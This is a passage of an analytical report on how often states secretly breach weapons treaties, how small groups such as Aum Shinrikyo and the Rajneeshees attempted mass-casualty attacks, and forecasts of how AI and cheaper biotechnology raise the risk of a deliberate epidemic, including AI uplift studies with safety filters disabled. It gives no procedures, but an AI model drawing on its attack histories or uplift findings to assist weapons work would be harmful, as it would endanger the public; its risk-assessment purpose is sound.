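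Governments had several chances to stop Khan. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by about 2000 and watched it for several years to identify its suppliers and customers. This gave them better evidence but allowed sales to continue.

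In October 2003, a ship called the BBC China was diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and in December he agreed to give up his programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, about 16 years after the first sale to Iran. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

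It is still unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew. Khan said in his confession that he had acted without permission, but he later retracted that claim.

Through the network, one leak of technology in the 1970s helped three states break the same treaty, so their cases are not independent.

### Syria before and after 2013

Syria promised not to use gas when it joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968. In August 2013, sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta. Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, recalls that laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the agent was sarin. Syria joined the convention that September under threat of American airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and inspectors verified their destruction.

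The declaration was false. By October 2024, Syria had amended it 20 times, according to SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group. Syria's air force also used sarin again in 2017. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that the OPCW's members treated these later attacks as proof that Syria had not declared everything. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors still could not find the missing weapons.

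Inspectors began to find Syria's undeclared chemical weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, adds that they included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. More than 100 other sites may have played a part in the programme, and 19 of the 26 questions that inspectors have raised about Syria's declaration are still open.

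Some evidence has already disappeared. When inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014.

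Syria's hidden chemical weapons took 4 years to expose if the 2017 sarin attacks count as exposure, and 13 if outsiders had to find the weapons. Using 13 would raise the median delay for the 12 secret breaches from 7 years to 8.

### Rates and undetected breaches

The next table gives a rate up to the end of 2025 for each treaty still in force. It counts a state once per treaty, and the intervals treat breaches as independent.

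| Treaty | Known breaches | Years in force | Breaches per decade, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6 | 56 | 1.1 (0.4 to 2.3) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 | 51 | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.7) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2 | 29 | 0.7 (0.1 to 2.5) |
| Geneva Protocol | 3 | 98 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.9) |

The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no inspectors, so a smaller share of biological breaches has probably come to light. The lower rate for biological weapons therefore does not show that states comply with that ban better.

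States secretly breached the top three treaties 11 times in 56 years, or 2.0 times a decade. One breach began in the 1970s, six in the 1980s, one in the 1990s, two in the 2000s and one in the 2010s. No known breach began in the 2020s. Compliance may have improved after the Cold War, especially as the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites from 1997.

But recent breaches have had less time to be discovered. Of the 12 secret breaches in the first table, only four came to light within five years and eight within ten. Suppose that states still begin two secret breaches a decade and that exposure takes as long as it did in those 12 cases. On average, 1.2 breaches would then have begun from 2020 to 2025, and outsiders would have found about one in eight of them by now, or 0.15 breaches. The chance of knowing about none would be 86% (e^(−0.15)). The lack of known breaches since 2020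 is therefore almost no evidence that states have stopped cheating.

Undetected breaches make the rate too low. They also make the median delay too short, because the breaches that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the list. If four more breaches have begun since 1970 and each stays hidden for more than 20 years, the true rate is 2.7 a decade rather than 2.0, and the true median delay is 11 years rather than 7. Nobody knows how many breaches are still hidden, so nobody can correct the figures properly.

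### Current allegations

Accusations are much more common than proof. This table separates the two for the main cases that governments and investigators raised in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Proven | Alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons in Syria | Hidden munitions; repeated use by Assad's forces | The full extent of the programme |
| Chemical weapons in Ukraine | CS, a tear gas, in samples from the battlefield | That Russia uses it regularly |
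| Chlorine in Sudan | No independent finding of use | That the army used chlorine in 2024 and made chlorine bombs |
| Death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny | No OPCW finding | That someone poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin |
| Nuclear work in Iran | Unexplained uranium particles at two undeclared sites | A present effort to build a bomb |
| Biological research in Russia, North Korea, Iran and China | No public proof of a current weapons programme | Work that breaks the convention |

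For Syria, OPCW investigators use the standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require. In January 2026 they concluded on that standard that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016 and injured 35 people. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed the use of tear gas in Ukraine but has not identified who used it. Britain has accused Russia, and Russia and Ukraine have accused each other.

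Some evidence supports the accusation that Sudan's army used chlorine as a weapon. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that the United States accused the army in April 2025 without publishing evidence, and that France 24 later traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) independently confirmed where the videos were filmed. In September 2026, former weapons investigators told The National that newly leaked material looked consistent with a rudimentary weapons programme. A Sudanese government committee says it found no evidence of use, but no independent inspectors have examined the sites.

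The head of the OPCW can't order an investigation in Sudan alone. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of another, but governments are reluctant to. Uzumcu recalls that no member would request one over the continuing attacks in Syria, so in 2014 he set up a separate fact-finding mission. The convention gives inspectors strong powers, but they can use them only if a government is willing to make a formal accusation.

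The rate depends heavily on what is counted. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States considered Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Adding Sudan and Libya makes six states, which would triple the rate to 2.1 a decade.

Governments can also be wrong about violations. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that investigators never found. The U.S. State Department (2025) made a narrower claim about Iran's nuclear work. It said that Iran had broken its duty to accept inspections by failing to explain the uranium particles and to provide required information, but that it had not built a weapon in 2024.

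### Bans that worked

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 it made this public, and IAEA inspectors compared its records with its remaining nuclear material and found no sign of a hidden bomb. Its biological programme was still in breach of another treaty at the time, which suggests that a government can honestly give up one kind of weapon while hiding another.

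In a 2005 report, the US State Department praised Libya for giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes (DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues Report Card on Weapons Agreements*). But Gaddafi had kept some mustard gas shells, which the new government declared after his fall in 2011. States can also leave weapons undeclared without intending to deceive. In the same report, the State Department commended Albania for finding old chemical weapons and agreeing to destroy them.

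Inspectors have verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared. The last was America's, in July 2023, which brought the total to about 72,000 tonnes from eight states. This greatly reduced what anyone could use or steal, though the inspections could not rule out hidden weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

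Nuclear weapons have also spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared in 1963, when only four states had them. A secret Pentagon memo that year listed eight more countries that could probably build a bomb within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only China, India and Israel have built one. The list was based on what countries could do, which is a poor guide to what their governments will choose to do.

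The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had roughly 150 members on average since 1970, or about 8,400 country-years. Six known breaches give a rate of 0.07% per country-year, and the rate would still be under 0.15% even if another six states had cheated without anyone finding out. North Korea is the only state to join the treaty and later build a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have built nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons research largely by its own choice, while American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection. If that protection weakened, more governments might decide they needed a bomb, and the low rate of violations since 1970 would be a poor guide to how many would break the treaty to get one.

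## How often small groups have attempted mass killing, and why most fell short

Since 1990, small groups and individuals have attacked or tried to attack with chemical, biological or radioactive material about eight times a year. Researchers can attribute 546 deaths to these attacks. The deadliest attack by a small group, on 11 September 2001, killed 2,977 people with hijacked airliners. The toll has probably been so low because few people want to kill thousands, most of those who do lack the skill or organisation, and police stop some of the rest. Some of these protections would hold up better than others if weapons became easier to make.

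### Anarchists and dynamite

Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, gave individuals much more destructive power. Some anarchists adopted it in the 1880s for what they called "propaganda by the deed", violence meant to inspire workers to revolt. The historian Richard Bach Jensen notes in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (2009) that people wrote about dynamite in apocalyptic terms, much as they later did about the atomic bomb.

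Anarchist attacks killed few people relative to the fear they caused. Jensen estimates that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five deaths a year. The deadliest anarchist attack anywhere, a bombing on Wall Street in 1920, killed 33 people by his count. Anarchists were often more successful with pistols and daggers than with bombs, and between 1894 and 1912 they assassinated seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers.

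Even at the height of anarchist violence, only a minority of the movement believed in carrying out massacres, according to *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*. Many attackers targeted a particular ruler or official. Dynamite also limited the death toll, because a bomb that one person could carry might kill dozens of people but not thousands.

Governments responded with the first international campaign against terrorism. After an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland in 1898, European governments held a conference in Rome, where police chiefs agreed in private to exchange more information. In 1904, ten governments signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and reporting their movements. Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign. A British delegate claimed that the Rome conference had prevented attacks for a year and a half,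 but Jensen could not find a specific attack that either agreement had stopped.

National police work has a better record. After an anarchist shot its king in 1900, Italy built a large network of informers abroad, and in 1906 its police found three bombs near a railway line the new king was due to use. But Jensen attributes most of the decline in anarchist violence in Italy and France to other causes, especially the growth of legal trade unions, which gave angry workers another outlet.

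Harsh repression tended to backfire. In Barcelona in 1896, a bomb at a religious procession killed twelve people. The authorities arrested more than 400 suspects, tortured many and condemned to death five men who were almost certainly innocent (Jensen 2014, *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses*). An Italian anarchist killed Spain's prime minister in revenge the next year.

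Russia had a far higher toll. Central authority partly collapsed during the revolution of 1905, and political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. Jensen cites an estimate that anarchists killed at least half of them. That is about 1,000 deaths a year, more than 200 times the yearly toll in all other countries. Anarchists had dynamite and pistols everywhere, so better weapons can't explain the difference. But the revolution weakened the police and also gave many more people a reason to kill, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

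### The Rajneeshees, 1984

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune in Oregon in the early 1980s. Their leaders wanted to take over the county government by making other residents too ill to vote in the November 1984 election. As a trial run, they contaminated food at ten local restaurants with bacteria. Nobody died, but *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency medicine, puts the number of people made ill at 751.

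Health officials began investigating within days, but they found no evidence of a crime and concluded that restaurant workers had probably spread the infection. Some residents and a congressman suspected the commune anyway. The police learned the truth about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his deputies and investigators found matching bacteria in the commune's laboratory.

Control failed completely in this case, since the group carried out its attack and escaped detection afterwards. No one died, mainly because the leaders had chosen an illness that rarely kills healthy adults. They also dropped their plan for election day.

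### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at more than $1 billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Asahara decided to bring the apocalypse about after the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election.

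Aum Shinrikyo tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. The best account of these failures is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project behind it, which interviewed former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that several later obstacles would probably have defeated it even if it had. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

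Japanese police had many chances to investigate. In 1989, cult members murdered a follower who wanted to leave. They then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, his wife and their baby son. Police did not solve these murders until 1995. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

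In June 1994, cult members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring more than 600. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) sets out what happened next, from interviews with Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation:

| Date | What the police knew or did |
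|---|---|
| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory reported traces of sarin's breakdown in soil near a cult site |
| 25 November | Officials drew up a plan to search the cult's buildings |
| 15 December | Senior officials decided that a search was premature |
| 24 February 1995 | Officials decided to search in early March |
| 17 March | Police agreed in effect on 22 March |
| 20 March | Cult members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains |
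| 22 March | Police searched the cult's buildings |

The subway attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000. Kakimi said the police had delayed their search because they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two kidnapping cases that were to justify it. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Lawfare, gives another reason: no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Either way, the police had strong reasons for suspicion four months before the attack and were slow to act. American agencies had not noticed the cult, and one senior official told Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen".

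The attack could have been much deadlier. Asahara expected a raid, and prosecutors later said he ordered the attack to disrupt it. His followers had only a few days to prepare, and both their sarin and their means of releasing it were poor. The police searches and arrests that followed ended the programme.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, so the case against him also depends on other evidence.

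If the FBI is right that Ivins was the attacker, he already had the training, the material and official permission to handle it. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The army had access to much of this information but didn't follow it up. After the attacks, investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, and the government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

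Each letter included either the word "anthrax" or an instruction to take penicillin, which helped to limit the deaths. Doctors also gave preventive antibiotics to thousands of people. A sender who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not have included a warning, and the FBI suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for the anthrax vaccine he had worked on.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

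Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to kill thousands. The 9/11 Commission Report found that American agencies had several pieces of information about the plot before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, and in March that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them on the day of the attacks. An FBI agent in Arizona had warned in July 2001 about extremists at flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, but nobody connected his case with the Arizona warning.

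The September 11 attacks could have killed more people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned them, first proposed hijacking ten aircraft, but Osama bin Laden considered this too complicated, and the plotters scaled back the plan. The planes hit the twin towers early in the day, when the buildings were less than half full. Passengers on the fourth plane fought the hijackers, who crashed it in a field.

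The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and killed 22 people in its two main sarin attacks. Al-Qaeda killed about 135 times as many using airliners it did not have to build, so its members only needed to learn how to hijack and steer them.

Groups that do not govern territory carried out one attack that killed at least 1,000 people in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. That is a rate of 1.8% a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 10%. The central estimate of the chance of at least one such attack in a 50-year period is 59%, but the interval is 2% to 99%.

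### Attacks and plots since 1990

The fullest count of attempts with unconventional weapons is the University of Maryland's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events that violent groups and individuals planned or carried out for ideological reasons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises the database, which covers 1990 to mid-2024 and uses only public sources. The yearly rates below are each count divided by 35.

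| Stage | Number | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots that never became attacks | 593 | 16.9 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 8.1 |
| Attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone | 65 | 1.9 |
| Attacks in which the agent killed at least 1,000 people | 0 | Up to 0.086 by the rule of three |

About 48% of the events got as far as an attack or attempted attack, and 23% of those killed someone. The true share of fatal attacks may be slightly higher, because Binder could not establish the number of deaths in 28 cases. The 48% figure is probably too high, since foiled plots are easier to keep secret than attacks. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database were attacks, presumably because nobody heard about any plots that failed earlier.

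Only 28 of the 284 attacks used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has involved a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. The rate of attacks with living pathogens is therefore much lower than the overall rate. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* cites a study that found unconventional weapons in fewer than 0.3% of all terrorist incidents.

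A few groups account for the busiest years, which an average doesn't show. Attacks surged when Aum was active in the early 1990s, when al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch turned to chemicals in 2007, and when the Islamic State fought in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017. The last year with more than ten events was 2017. The decline since then may be real, but one new group with Aum's ambitions could reverse it.

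Counts from different editions of the database do not give a reliable trend. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced an earlier edition with 517 events up to 2017, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a later one. Researchers keep adding old cases as they come to light, so the total can grow even in years with few new events.

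### Motive, skill and policing

The cases differ in which obstacles were present:

| Case | Wanted thousands of deaths? | Had the skill and organisation? | Did police prevent it? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees | No | Enough to cause illness | No | 0 |
| Aum, biological attacks | Yes | No | They delayed it by accident | 0 |
| Aum, sarin attacks | Yes | Partly | No, they acted too late | 22 |
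| Anthrax letters | Probably not | Yes | No | 5 |
| 11 September 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | 2,977 |

Thousands died only when the attackers had the motive and the ability, and the police failed to stop them. These cases are famous because the attacks went ahead, so they cannot show how much policing achieves overall.

The best evidence that few people have the motive comes from people who already have the means. Roughly 10,000 people in the United States have had official approval to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in a typical year since 2001. If the FBI is right about Ivins, then in about 25 years, or roughly 250,000 person-years, one scientist with such access has used it to kill. Even he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as he could. But the government vets these people, so the rate could easily be higher in the general population.

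Aum killed people with a chemical weapon but not with biological ones, under the same leaders and with the same money and the same negligent police. A lack of motive therefore can't explain its biological failures. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig told an audience that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical. The cult's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and was not well versed in working with bacteria.

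Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that secrecy stops scientists from sharing practical knowledge fits Aum well. The cult kept its weapons work within a small inner circle, and leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Skilled recruits alone might therefore not have made the programme succeed. Policing can also hinder such groups without any arrests, since fear of the police is one reason they keep their work secret.

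Most people who try to use such weapons have little relevant skill, according to Binder. A study described in Maryland Today found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist will pursue chemical or biological weapons. Still, Binder identifies 12 individuals, all with criminal rather than ideological motives, whose plots each killed at least five people. Together they killed 203 people, about 17 each, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Low skill therefore seems to limit the size of attacks without preventing them.

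Plotters who give up often turn to something simpler. In at least 12 of the 32 plots in the database that are known to have been abandoned, the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. They still wanted to kill, so difficulty or fear of detection must have put them off the first plan.

The clearest sign that policing matters comes from 1990, when police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. CNAS describes the police as "remarkably lax" but reports that their occasional actions made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

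More recent evidence supports this. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plot, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plot before police stopped the cell. Binder also finds that the number of foiled and abandoned plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement. At least 43% of the attacks in the database took place in or near an active insurgency, where the police are usually weak. But insurgents also have more people and resources than most terrorists, so weak policing may not be the main reason so many attacks happen there.

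### If the weapons became easier to make

If attacks required less skill, attackers' lack of it would protect people less. How much less depends on whether the hardest step becomes easier, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Poor organisation would still hinder a large group like Aum, but not one person who could do the work alone.

Policing would remain only partly effective, because it relies on difficult projects taking a long time and involving many people. If police have a 5% chance of discovering a plot in any given month, a five-year project has a 5% chance of escaping notice (0.95^60), but a three-month project has an 86% chance (0.95^3). Aum's long effort left a trail of murders, kidnappings, smells and contaminated soil. Bleek suggests that punishing a group's early crimes may prevent worse ones, but a lone attacker may not commit any early crimes.

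In 1874, Italian police spies infiltrated groups planning a revolt near Bologna, and the police arrested the leaders before it began. In 1894, bombers probably acting alone struck the Italian parliament and two ministries, and the police never identified them. Jensen finds that fewer than a handful of the hundreds of anarchist attacks came from large conspiracies. The police could not prevent most of these attacks, and deaths stayed low largely because each attacker could do only limited damage.

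Lack of motive should be the barrier that easier weapons weaken least, since they do not by themselves make anyone want to kill thousands. But if many more people become capable of mass killing, the small share who want to do it can still be many people. Attackers with limited aims could also kill more people than they intend if they use a more powerful weapon. Binder reports that some of the worst criminal poisonings and gas attacks caused mass casualties through ignorance or indifference. The Rajneeshees could predict roughly how ill their victims would become, but someone who released a contagious disease for an equally limited purpose might not be able to contain it.

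## Whether AI and cheaper biotechnology raise the rate

Artificial intelligence (AI) has probably already made a deliberate epidemic slightly more likely. It could make the yearly chance several times higher if it taught many untrained people to make viruses. Forecasters have no past rate to scale up, because no small group has ever started an epidemic that killed thousands. Instead, they split the risk into parts they can estimate separately and ask which parts a new technology would change.

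### The GovAI model

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, published a detailed calculation of this kind in 2025. It covers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share able to make a known virus × share whom nobody stops × share who try in a year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in such an epidemic

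Multiplying all but the last quantity gives the yearly chance of an epidemic. The table gives his estimates for three groups of people. Where a cell has two numbers, the one after the arrow applies if AI passes two tests and nobody adds new safeguards. AI passes the first test if a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It passes the second if it helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates satisfactory.

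| Quantity | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Not stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year (the product) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

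The last row adds up to 0.0081 attacks a year without the new AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range. (His tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his results make sense only if it is the share who would not be. His summary also gives 33% where the later tables give 26%.)

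Over 50 years, his figures imply a 7% chance of at least one such epidemic without the new AI and a 41% chance with it. These estimates assume that the attacks are fully independent, which they aren't. The 20% is partly based on a 40% chance that at least one known virus could cause such an epidemic, and if none could, every attack would fail. Allowing for this lowers the 41% to about 29%, although new research within the 50 years could change whether any known virus is capable of this.

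The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely to attack. People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks without the new AI and about a fifth with it. Nearly half of the rise in risk depends on Righetti's assumption that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try if they thought they could succeed. Without that assumption, the yearly risk rises to 0.7%.

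### How uncertain the estimates are

Righetti's 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the new AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Most of the uncertainty comes from quantities that affect both estimates, such as how many people want to attack, so the estimated sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either rate.

He had little evidence about willingness. Past cases of people who sought biological agents suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1 per million Americans. He chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Secrecy also limits the evidence. Public sources record about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a plant poison, or roughly one every three years. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that more than ten people a year intended to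 use it.

These quantities also interact. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both brings the total above 100,000. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly worries that AI will give skill to malicious people of average ability, who until now have rarely had it.

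Righetti used past natural epidemics to estimate an average of about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Multiplying his two rates by this average gives about 3,750 and 26,000 deaths a year. He reports 2,000 and 14,000 because he uses medians, which are lower than averages when a few simulations have enormous death tolls. A planner who wants the average loss would therefore need higher figures than his.

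Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% a year (interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% a year (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). The specialists alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. All 11 had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their broad agreement is weaker support than it looks. Some individual ranges did not overlap.

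The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of cheaper equipment. Righetti assumes that the equipment costs $10,000 to $100,000 and that about 60% of the PhDs and 30% of everyone else could afford it. If it became cheap enough for everyone to afford, the yearly chance would roughly double, from 0.16% to 0.34%. If the tools also became easier to use, the chance would rise further.

### Earlier forecasts and a larger survey

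Righetti's starting rate is similar to an older estimate that did not involve AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with a report for the US government on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It put the yearly chance that an accident in American laboratories would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They multiplied this by four to cover the rest of the world, then doubled it because the report described deliberate misuse as about as serious a risk as accidents. Misuse therefore accounts for 0.008% to 0.4% a year. Righetti's 0.15% falls within that range, though the two define the event differently.

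They then estimated the risk of human extinction by assuming that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause it, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". Like Bostrom, they warn that past rates leave out the danger of much wider access to weapons.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included questions on biological risks. Williams, who wrote up those results with the institute, reports that participants disagreed about whether to count only confirmed past uses of biological weapons or also suspected and attempted ones. Most counted only events that exactly matched the question, so their historical rate for most kinds of attack was zero.

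Seven specialists in biological risks gave a median 1% chance that disease would drive humanity to extinction by 2100, while 77 superforecasters gave 0.012%, about 80 times lower. The two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, so the gap must come from something else, perhaps how deadly each group thought the worst outbreak could be. The institute had recruited some of the specialists through organisations that work on extinction risks, so they may have been more worried than other specialists.

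A larger survey in 2025 asked directly about AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question wasn't limited to lone attackers. (Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

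| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Pandemic from misuse of virus research | 0.008% to 0.4% |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group | 0.15% |
| Righetti | The same, if AI passes his two tests | 1.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median specialist | Human-caused epidemic | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median specialist | The same, if AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% |

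Both 2025 sources estimate that AI will raise the risk five to seven times, but the estimates are not independent, because Righetti used the survey in choosing his numbers. All these figures are judgements, like the Ord estimate that Thorstad criticised.

### Which conditions AI has met

AI has already met the condition behind the 1.5%. The test used, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The institute found that o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most of the institute's respondents had not expected AI to match that team until after 2030. By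 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61% (Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

Taken literally, the survey now implies a risk of 1.5% a year. But a specialist who gave both median answers must have thought the condition had at most a 20% chance of being met, because that chance multiplied by 1.5% can't exceed the overall forecast of 0.3%. Such a person was probably imagining a more advanced AI that could also teach a beginner to do the work. A high test score that arrives years early is weaker evidence of that ability.

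Studies of biology tasks done on a computer suggest that AI helps beginners a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, AI raised their score from 5% to 28%, which is higher than the average virologist's.

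The benefit almost disappeared in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that imitate making a virus, using a harmless one. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI models had their safety filters switched off, so refusals can't explain the result.

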